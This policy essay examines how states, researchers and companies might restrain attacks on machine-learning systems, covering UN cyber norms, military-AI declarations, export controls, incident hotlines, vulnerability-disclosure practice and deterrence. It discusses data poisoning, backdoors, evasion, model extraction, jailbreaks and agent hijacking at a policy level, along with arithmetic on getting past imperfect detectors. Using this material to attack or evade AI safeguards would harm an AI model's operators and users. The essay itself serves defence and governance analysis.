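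The parties will spend two years working out an instrument, and the experts may recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while American delegates looked for a compromise, and China and Iran were open to a new protocol (summarized in Romanian in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*). IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among the countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 lists them among those that opposed such rules.

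Most governments would probably support some limit, but the states with the most to give up would resist. Governments that want a limit could negotiate one outside the UN talks, as supporters of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions did. The CNAS study cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's objection that a ban is hardly a success if the states that make or use the weapon don't join.

The major powers do not automatically agree even on nuclear command. A UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists the United States and Russia among the opponents. That resolution concerned a state's use of AI in its own nuclear systems. A promise not to corrupt a rival's systems would require less of the two countries, since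 neither would have to change how it runs its own forces.

It is unclear whether any state has formally proposed a treaty on attacks on machine learning. Human Rights Watch and Løvold mention no such proposal in their accounts of the Geneva talks, which dealt with weapons that use AI. If a government did propose one, a ban on attacking nuclear warning systems would be the most likely to succeed. It would depend mainly on China, Russia and the United States, and the dialogue on nuclear risks that their leaders promised in Shenzhen would be a better place to negotiate it than a forum where 128 states must agree.

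## Can codes of conduct and voluntary norms between states restrain them?

A government can limit its own attacks without waiting for a treaty, in the hope that others will follow. Lohn suggested in 2020 that the United States do this, mainly out of self-interest. The country is among those best placed to benefit from AI, so it has the most to lose if AI is easy to attack. Lohn also thought restraint might help the government win over AI specialists, whom national security officials wanted to recruit.

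Lohn accepted that states at war might attack each other's military AI regardless of norms, but thought clear limits on attacking civilian systems and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, could help. Even for these systems, Lohn wrote, "norms alone will not solve this problem", because adversaries will decide for themselves whether to show restraint.

The United States could gain the recruiting advantage even if China ignored its example, but its systems would become safer only if rivals reciprocated, which it could not easily verify. A norm against attacking civilian systems would do little to limit military operations, but it is harder to follow than it sounds because civilian and military models often learn from the same public data. A spy who poisons a public image dataset so that a military model misses tanks may also damage the software in a car.

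Lohn had more confidence in careful design. A sticker can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, but the car will still stop if its software also takes into account that junctions usually have stop signs and it uses lasers to detect crossing traffic.

### The UN's eleven norms

States have agreed on voluntary norms for computer systems in general. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts drew up eleven norms, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. Another expert group added guidance in 2021. The norms predate most worries about attacks on machine learning, but several apply to such attacks.

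| Norm | What states should do | Bearing on attacks on machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| **(a)** | Cooperate to make computer systems more secure and prevent harmful practices | Too general to settle a case |
| **(b)** | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is | A reason not to blame a rival for what may be an ordinary fault |
| **(c)** | Not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful acts | Covers poisoners who work from a state's territory, if the poisoning is unlawful |
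| **(d)** | Help each other against criminals and terrorists | Covers gangs that attack models |
| **(e)** | Respect human rights online | Limits how far a state may go in removing false articles |
| **(f)** | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law | Covers a poisoned model that runs a power grid |
| **(g)** | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Includes the models it relies on |
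| **(h)** | Respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | Could help a victim trace poisoned data |
| **(i)** | Protect supply chains and try to prevent hidden harmful functions | Closest to backdoors |
| **(j)** | Encourage people to report vulnerabilities, and share remedies | Fits poorly where no remedy exists |
| **(k)** | Not harm other states' computer emergency teams or misuse their own | Protects the people who would investigate an attack |

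Norm (f) comes closest to the line Lohn wanted. In their 2021 guidance, United Nations experts gave health care, energy, water, finance and elections as examples of critical infrastructure, but left each state to decide what to include. The norm covers only intentional damage from conduct that already breaks international law. Whether poisoning in peacetime does so is disputed, so a government that considers secret poisoning lawful could accept the norm and continue the practice.

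The experts named backdoors as an example of the "harmful hidden functions" in norm (i), and suggested that states consider prohibiting anyone from putting such functions into products. They had ordinary software and equipment in mind, but the phrase also describes a backdoor in a model well. It fits poisoned web pages less well, because nobody sold those pages to the developer as a product.

Norm (j) relies on someone finding a flaw and telling the maker, who then fixes it. Learned models are hard to patch, so the last step often fails. Reporting still has some value, since other users of the same model could add a backup or switch it off. But publishing the details might help attackers for longer than it helps defenders.

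### What the UN has added since 2021

From 2021 to 2025, a working group open to all UN members discussed these subjects. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states underscored the need to ensure "the safety and security of AI systems" and of their training data. This statement is in the chapter on threats rather than the one on norms, and it creates no expectation that states will refrain from attacking one another's AI systems.

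In 2024 South Africa proposed a new norm covering both cyber operations that use AI and "attacks on AI systems", according to *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). China had earlier suggested that companies should not install backdoors in their products to control users' systems, and Iran had suggested that states should not abuse supply chains to create vulnerabilities. The group did not reach consensus on any of these proposals.

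The disagreement was mostly about norms in general. Delegations spoke on the subject more than 800 times, and Kastelic describes a lasting split. Most Western states thought the existing norms were sufficient and the problem was poor compliance. Russia, Iran, Cuba and others wanted a binding treaty or additional norms. A proposal on attacks on AI therefore had to overcome opposition to any new norm.

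The group also disagreed about attribution. Some governments consider it a sovereign decision for each state. China, Cuba and Pakistan favoured an impartial international body, and Russia demanded proof by "undisputable technical facts". Few victims of data poisoning could meet that standard, because the forensic evidence is usually probabilistic. An impartial body might be more credible, but it would need access to the victim's model.

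A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced the working group in 2026 and held its first substantive meeting from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that delegates discussed AI mostly as a tool that makes hacking faster and easier for less skilled attackers. Some also asked the new body not to duplicate other UN discussions on AI. That is sensible for most AI policy, but it could mean that no UN forum addresses attacks on AI systems, since the separate talks on military AI deal mainly with how armies use AI.

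The old dispute continued in the Global Mechanism. Kommersant reports that Russia and several other states wanted any new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, wanted them to be voluntary. One of the Mechanism's two working groups will examine how new technology affects critical infrastructure, and it would be a natural place to discuss poisoned models.

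The people who know most about machine learning models may be absent from UN talks on cyber rules. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) report in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that objections from governments kept out 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to attend. Russia alone objected to 43. A single state can exclude an organisation without giving a reason.

### Declarations on military AI

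The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and for security measures to stop irresponsible actors from acquiring military AI. The security measures would apply to stealing a model, but hardly to deceiving one. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

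The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states support it, but China and Russia do not. Its signatories agree to test the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of their military AI throughout its life, and to be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. Doing both would make an army's systems harder to attack, but the signatories do not promise to refrain from attacking anyone else's.

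The General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024. In it, states affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a system's life. According to Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, they repeated this a year later in resolution 80/58 and specified that the stages run from early design through purchase and use to retirement. They also recognised a need to narrow the gap in AI between richer and poorer countries. These provisions concern the duties of the state that owns the AI. They could perhaps indirectly cover an attacker who corrupts a weapon during its design, since design is part of its life cycle, but that reading stretches the text.

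The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against its successor. American delegates told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military AI, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules plan to meet again at a summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

Argüello, of the NPSGlobal Foundation, spoke at talks in Geneva in June 2026 that produced some practical proposals. Argüello borrows from the nuclear industry, which records what material exists, where it is and who controls it. Armed forces would keep a similar list of their models, sensitive datasets, software updates and suppliers, and would protect the data against poisoning. An army with such a list could quickly find every system trained on a corrupted dataset. In the earlier example, where a rival poisons images meant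 for a tank detector, the list would show whether the missile-warning model was trained on the same images. Argüello's proposals do not require states to disclose sensitive capabilities, which removes the main obstacle to inspections.

UNIDIR planned to open a forum on military AI in October 2026, according to WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026). Its agenda includes voluntary guidelines for companies and a shared vocabulary for terms such as "safety" and "security". The vocabulary is useful because governments that use one word for both a model that fails on its own and a model that somebody has sabotaged will find it hard to agree on a rule about sabotage.

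### Controls on selling attack tools

States could also restrict trade in the tools. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with military uses. In 2013, worried about companies selling spyware to repressive states, they agreed to control the equipment and software that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. They defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

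Security researchers objected strongly when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015. Researchers in different countries routinely send each other working attacks so that the software's maker can fix the flaw, and the rule could have required a licence each time. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo over the legal uncertainty. The American government dropped its draft and returned to the negotiations, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

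The controls would catch few attacks on machine learning. A program that designs a pattern for a truck runs on the attacker's own computer and never enters the target's. A false article is not software. A tool for breaking into a server to alter training images would be covered, but only because of the break-in. The arrangement also exempts software that is already public, including the widely available attack code Lohn described. Broadening the definition would bring back the objections of 2015, and they would be stronger because defenders need the same tools.

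In 2024 Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a separate effort to deal with companies that sell hacking tools and services. More than 20 states have backed its code of practice, published in 2025. These states agree to use such tools lawfully and precisely, to supervise how they are used, and to hold companies and officials to account. Kastelic reports that some governments drew on the process when they asked the UN working group for more guidance under norm (i).

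The code could matter if a government hired a company to break into a laboratory and plant a backdoor. It would not apply to a company that wrote thousands of false articles for chatbots to find, because that involves no break-in.

### Did the 2015 promise work?

It is hard to tell from the UN's norms whether unverified promises change what states do, because nobody systematically measured state hacking before and after 2015. *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion article on CircleID, argues that governments' conduct has not meaningfully changed after decades of agreed documents. Its main example is norm (c). Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos have tolerated large online fraud centres that criminals run in known locations on their territory. This is good evidence that one norm failed, but it doesn't show what states would have done without any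 norms.

One test of voluntary norms is the promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on 25 September 2015. Each said his government would not steal companies' secrets through hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its own companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The agreement provided for no inspections, but American security companies could count many of the break-ins on their customers' networks.

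The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised in September 2015 that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. It was steepest in the months just before the two leaders met. FireEye pointed to several causes besides the promise, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces and American pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions in the summer of 2015.

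Some of the fall may also reflect better hiding. Suppose, with invented detection rates, that a company finds 40 percent of all break-ins in the first year and detects 100, which means 250 took place. Two years later it detects 10. If it still finds 40 percent, the true number is 25, a fall of 90 percent. If the hackers have become more careful and it finds only 20 percent, the true number is 50, a fall of 80 percent. The detection rate would have to drop to 4 percent to explain the whole decline, so the decline was probably real.

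China's restraint under its 2015 agreement with the United States did not last. Within weeks of the summit that produced the agreement, the security company CrowdStrike had already reported attempted attacks on American technology and drug companies. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. By then, relations between the two countries had worsened and a trade war had begun.

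The 2015 promise may have helped for a year or two, most likely because it came with a credible threat and victims could notice a breach. Both conditions are easier to meet for model extraction than for the other attacks discussed here. Companies that sell access to a chatbot can count suspicious runs of questions, much as FireEye counted break-ins, and extraction for commercial gain closely resembles what the promise covered. It would be almost impossible to tell whether states were keeping a similar promise about poisoning, because nobody knows how many poisoned models there are now.

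### Hotlines and incident notices

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make it less likely that one state will misread another's actions. The 1971 duty to report signs of interference with missile warning systems is an early example. These measures suit attacks on machine learning because they don't require anyone to prove that an attack took place.

The UN already has a global directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for serious computer incidents, and its organisers held practice exercises in March 2025. UN experts had recommended standard message forms that still work when some facts are missing, as they nearly always would be in a suspected poisoning attack. They also expected a state that receives a complaint to acknowledge receipt, and made clear that doing so is not an admission.

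The United States and China announced their own channel for incidents involving AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House called these "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", while Beijing called them "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

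Neither version defines an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentioned AI agents that break into foreign computers, research accidents, deliberate attacks that use AI, and accidental cyberattacks that shut down a hospital. None of these is an attack on an AI system. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first need laws requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A suspected poisoning might never reach that threshold, because the first sign is usually a model making mistakes.

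A communication channel is also useful only if the other state answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call with its defence minister. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue for regular contact before an emergency in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

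The earlier example of a false missile warning shows what a call could achieve. State A has learned that state B broke into the developer of A's warning model, and A will raise its alert level if it thinks the probability of sabotage is above 10 percent.

Suppose A now calls B and asks for more than a denial, such as a list of the files B's spies copied, which A can check. Suppose B would hand over a true list 80 percent of the time if it were innocent of sabotage, and 20 percent of the time if it were guilty (these figures, like the others, are invented). A true list would then divide the odds of sabotage by four, and a refusal would multiply them by four.

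| | Before the call | B hands over the list | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A promise that A largely trusts** | 24 percent | 7 percent: stay calm | 56 percent: raise the alert |
| **No promise** | 60 percent | 27 percent: raise the alert | 86 percent: raise the alert |

In this example, the call prevents an alert only where a promise already exists. The list would also have to reveal an intelligence operation, so even an innocent government might refuse to provide it, and its silence would make matters worse. The two governments could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance what each should hand over.

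### What the latest statements would do

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their short statement included no way to check compliance. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Trump said they had also agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this.

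Britain wants something broader. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public and stays out of the wrong hands. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027 but has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. American support is uncertain. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

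Suppose a model that American hospitals use to read scans starts to miss tumours, and investigators suspect that a Chinese agency poisoned its training data.

| Measure | What would follow |
|---|---|
| **UN norms** | American officials should weigh all the evidence before accusing China, and are encouraged to consult it. If the activity came from Chinese territory, China should help to investigate. |
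| **UN contact directory** | The Americans know whom to call, and China should acknowledge the message. |
| **US–China incident channel** | It can carry the question, if both governments treat a suspected poisoning as an incident. |
| **2024 statement on nuclear weapons** | Nothing for a hospital. If the model detected missiles, a person could still question a false alarm, but might be looking at the same corrupted data. |
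| **Shenzhen summit** | No procedure yet. The nuclear dialogue could discuss poisoned warning models. |
| **Declarations on military AI** | Nothing for a hospital. An army that had kept its promises would have tested its model and could switch it off. |
| **Manchester Compact, if adopted** | The developer reports the failure quickly and independent experts examine its precautions. It puts no duty on the state behind the poisoning. |

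### Lists of what is off limits

States can also tell each other which targets to leave alone. In June 2021 Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that Russia should not attack by cyber or other means. The categories, which include finance, food, energy and the defence industry, cover so much of the economy that the list showed little about which targets mattered most. Russia did not publicly accept the list.

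India and Pakistan have done this more successfully. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, including in years when their troops fought each other. The agreement has no inspectors. It has probably lasted because a damaged reactor near the border would harm both countries and because the sites are few and fixed.

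States could agree on a list of functions, such as missile warning, nuclear command and the control of nuclear power stations, and promise not to tamper with any model that performs them. An attacker would learn nothing new from a list that named functions rather than the datasets behind them, since everyone knows that nuclear states watch for missiles. The promise would not prevent accidental damage through shared data, so each state would still have to keep separate, well-guarded training data for those few functions.

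## Can researchers and companies restrain them through professional norms?

University researchers and company engineers invented most of the attacks that governments might promise to give up, and they still publish most of their work. Between September 2025 and September 2026, a group at Waseda University in Japan used software trained to recognise papers on adversarial examples, the altered inputs that attackers use for evasion, and identified 2,806 new ones.

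The same people often find attacks and build defences. They could limit misuse by warning developers before publishing, withholding working code, reviewing papers for possible misuse, or refusing offensive work for governments.

### Warning the developer first

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually give the maker a limited time, often about 90 days, to write a patch before they publish the details. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such reports when a flaw affects several companies. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, expects authors who expose a security flaw to follow the owner's disclosure procedures.

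In July 2022 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on whether this routine suits machine learning. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, explain why it often does not. Retraining a model to remove a flaw can be expensive, reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs and introduce new flaws. Companies that retrain their models frequently may be running a version to which a report no longer applies. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Someone who wears sunglasses to avoid face recognition has altered the input, but few people would call that an attack.

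In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a machine learning model in the US national vulnerability database. It concerned a spam filter that an attacker could copy by model extraction and then learn to get past.

The workshop participants disagreed about how to handle flaws that can't be patched. One thought such flaws should stay secret for longer, because publishing them makes attacks more likely. Another thought users should hear about them promptly so that they could take their own precautions. The participants did agree that companies should adapt their existing procedures to AI rather than create separate ones.

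More companies now accept such reports, but many still have no procedure for handling them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 percent offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18 percent mentioned AI in their rules. The table shows how many times the companies' rules explicitly accept or exclude each kind of attack.

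| Kind of attack | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Evasion** | 4 | 1 |
| **Data poisoning** | 6 | 1 |
| **Model extraction** | 9 | 1 |
| **Prompt injection** | 10 | 4 |
| **Jailbreaks** | 3 | 8 |

The numbers are small because most companies' rules don't mention any of these attacks. Companies are most willing to accept reports about threats to their own property, such as model extraction. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because it may not be feasible to prevent them completely.

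In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme that accepts reports of prompt injection against its AI agents if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold makes sense for systems whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. OpenAI also fixed a problem in ChatGPT's agent within one business day. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, US government testers had combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent and succeeded about half the time. The fix was probably quick because part of the attack relied on flaws that engineers know how to patch.

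Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who test AI models, object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) to the secrecy agreements that some companies require. These agreements can stop a researcher from publishing a flaw even after the company has fixed it, and may also stop the researcher from warning other companies whose models share it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

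Government pressure can change company practice quickly. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and could apparently use it to help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access to it (CNAS, 2026). The severity of the flaw is disputed. Anthropic later opened a reporting programme for such jailbreaks that requires no secrecy agreement and lets researchers warn other companies.

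Many researchers still do not know where to send a report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The team also built a tool that can send one report to several developers and coordinators, which is useful for attacks that transfer between models.

These arrangements suit commercial products much better than weapons. A researcher who discovers a paint pattern that defeats most drone software can warn the companies that sell it, but has no obvious way to warn every army that uses it. The researcher also may not want to, because helping an army fix its drones means taking a side.

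### The legal risk to researchers

Testing someone else's system can be a crime. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids unauthorised access to a computer. Musser and colleagues point out that many attacks on machine learning need no such access. But the Act also forbids damaging a computer by sending it code or commands, and it defines damage broadly enough that a researcher who corrupts a model through its ordinary inputs might violate the law.

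The workshop advised against a new law on attacking AI, since a broad one could also criminalise legitimate research. Existing laws cover much of the malicious conduct. For example, a person who put tape on a stop sign and caused a self-driving car to crash could face a charge of endangerment.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws for many companies, says this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. In January 2026 it introduced a standard promise. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does.

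Researchers also risk losing access to the systems they study. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies implicitly threatened to ban people who exposed safety flaws. Protection has since become fairly common among companies that explicitly address AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found some form of legal protection in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18 percent of the others. A company's promise of protection binds only that company, and would not help a researcher accused of probing a foreign army's systems.

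### Withholding code and reviewing papers

Computer science conferences encourage researchers to publish their code so that others can check the results. USENIX, an association that runs a leading computer security conference, will require authors to release whatever they can for its 2027 meeting, but they may withhold material because of "adversarial risk". The 2026 rules allowed authors to withhold some sensitive items, such as attacks on software flaws unknown to the software's maker, but USENIX would reject a paper if its authors withheld code without a satisfactory reason.

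Withholding code hinders amateurs more than governments, which can hire people to rebuild a method from its description. Secrecy is more useful for a specific item, such as a prompt that still works against a model in use.

Reviewing papers for misuse has limited force. NeurIPS reviewers are supposed to consider its code of ethics, and the conference can withdraw a published paper that violates it. NeurIPS (2026) explains in its call for ethics reviewers that a separate ethics review takes place mainly when reviewers raise a concern, and that the main reviewers alone decide whether to accept the paper. USENIX reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX required an ethics appendix in 2026 but only recommends one for 2027.

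Peer review also comes too late to keep a method secret. USENIX lets authors post papers online during review, so rejecting a paper may only deny its authors recognition.

### Refusing to work for governments

NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. A pattern that makes a drone miss its target arguably makes the drone less lethal, so the rule would allow much of the research that armies might want for attacking each other's AI.

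Researchers and engineers have sometimes refused military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Also in 2018, more than 50 researchers boycotted the South Korean university KAIST over a new laboratory opened with an arms manufacturer. They ended the boycott within days, after KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. A military laboratory that works in secret does not depend on colleagues abroad as KAIST did, so a boycott would put less pressure on it.

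Since defenders need attack research too, a workable pledge would let researchers help a government attack its own systems but not anyone else's. It is unclear whether any group has made such a pledge. A researcher also might not know how an employer later used the work.

### Should researchers publish at all?

Publishing an attack helps defenders only if they can respond to it. Let f be the share of affected systems that their owners would fix or switch off after publication, and k the probability that an attacker already knows the method. Without publication, every system is exposed, but only with probability k. After publication, the attacker certainly knows the method, but only a share 1 − f of the systems is still exposed. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage when 1 − f is less than k, or

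f + k > 1

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that owners patch 90 percent of affected systems after learning of an ordinary software flaw. Publication then helps if the chance that an attacker already knows of the flaw is above 10 percent. If owners can protect only 20 percent of the systems that share a flaw in a model, that chance has to be above 80 percent. The lack of patches therefore strengthens the case for secrecy.

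Supporters of openness reply that powerful states will probably find the attacks anyway. Secrecy would then leave hospitals and smaller countries trusting systems that those states knew how to break. This argument is convincing for general methods, which thousands of papers already describe, but weaker for a newly discovered flaw in one product, where a private warning gives the developer time to act before attackers learn of it.

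The formula also leaves out systems not yet built. A defence ministry that knows how easily image models fail can design new systems to combine cameras with other sensors, even if nobody can repair the models already in use.

### Fission in 1940 and recombinant DNA in 1975

Physicists faced a similar choice after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to withhold results on the neutrons that fission releases, because those neutrons might make a bomb possible. The effort failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after the war began. The American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to delay them. Authors could still get credit after the war because the journals recorded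 when they submitted their work.

One of the withheld results showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists obtained a discouraging result with impure graphite in 1941, and their project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered. The silence also led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov to infer that the Americans were working on a bomb. He noticed in 1942 that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin. The voluntary system was important for about two years, until the Manhattan Project placed the research under military secrecy. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb in 1949.

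Biologists restricted their experiments rather than their publications. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because altered bacteria might spread disease. Laboratories appear to have complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

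Scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments for about seven months before the 1975 Asilomar conference. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was expanding its secret biological weapons programme. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. It relaxed most of them within about five years as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than feared.

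The secrecy of 1940 would be hard to repeat for attacks on machine learning, because it involved a small field, a few journals and a common enemy, whereas researchers in many rival countries now publish thousands of papers online. Asilomar is a more practical model for preventing accidents. Researchers who study data poisoning could agree never to release poisoned text or models where other developers might train on them. Every developer would benefit, and research funders could enforce the rule.

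### Secret programmes and other countries

Publication norms do not restrain staff in classified programmes, who can read every open paper without submitting any of their own. If civilian researchers withheld more of their work, the gap between what governments know and what the public knows would therefore grow.

Disclosure rules also differ between countries. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Its rules also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher who privately warns a Chinese company may therefore also be informing the Chinese state before a fix exists. It is unclear how far these rules cover flaws in machine learning models. US agencies decide case by case whether to report a software flaw to the maker or keep it for spying.

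Researchers' attitudes could still influence governments through recruitment, since Lohn saw better recruitment as one advantage of official restraint. Many AI specialists are willing to do defensive work for a government. Britain has hired experts in adversarial machine learning who help companies find weaknesses in their models, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But they would not necessarily leave if another agency attacked foreign systems, and they might never learn of the attacks.

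A government's restraint can attract recruits only if they know about it and believe it, and outsiders could not easily check whether the government was keeping its promise. Exposure of an attack might affect recruitment more. For example, if a government carried out Conti's proposal to poison a rival's AI through a university laboratory and was exposed, researchers could come to distrust both the government and their foreign colleagues. Other specialists might be more willing to join a government that used every available means against its rivals, so the overall effect on recruitment is uncertain.

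## Can deterrence work when attacks are secret and deniable?

Deterrence tries to change what an attacker expects to gain or lose, while promises and professional norms rely on the attacker's willingness to hold back. The political scientist Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) describes how states can deter ordinary hacking through denial, punishment, entanglement and norms. Entanglement means that an attack would also harm the attacker's own interests, and norms deter by damaging a rule-breaker's reputation. Denial and entanglement can work even if nobody learns who attacked, which is a large advantage when attacks are so hard to trace.

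### What is a 99 percent detector worth?

The warning that Hoffman quotes from Sven Krasser, about a 99 percent detector and 500 attempts, follows from a simple formula. If a detector misses a share m of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)^n

With m at 0.01 and n at 500, the chance of at least one success is 99.3 percent. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with invented figures for the backup and the lockout.

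| Situation | Chance that the attacker gets through |
|---|---|
| **500 independent attempts** | 99.3% |
| **The same, with a backup that stops half of what the detector misses** | 92% |
| **The same, with a backup that stops 90 percent of what the detector misses** | 39% |
| **No backup, but the defender shuts the attacker out after 10 failures** | 9.6% |
| **The attacker submits one identical file 500 times** | 1% |

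Sending the same file repeatedly is no better than sending it once, because a detector normally gives it the same verdict each time. Real attackers vary their attempts and learn from each refusal, so they may do better than the formula predicts. Attacks also often transfer between models, so one successful attack may work against several systems.

The formula assumes that the defender ignores failed attempts, although each one is a warning. Attackers are difficult to shut out on the internet because they can return under another name. They have fewer chances on a battlefield because, as Hoffman notes, autonomous weapons may meet an opponent only in separate engagements.

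A backup helps most if it fails for different reasons than the main system. Two camera models trained on similar pictures may share a blind spot, but radar is less likely to miss a truck because of its paint. Hoffman cites research by Colbaugh and Glass suggesting that combining several algorithms in one system may not make it truly robust.

Whether a human check helps depends on the mistake the attacker wants the software to make. Someone who reviews everything the software flags can spot a painted decoy, but never sees a tank that the software missed. To catch that kind of evasion, people would also have to review a sample of what the software did not flag.

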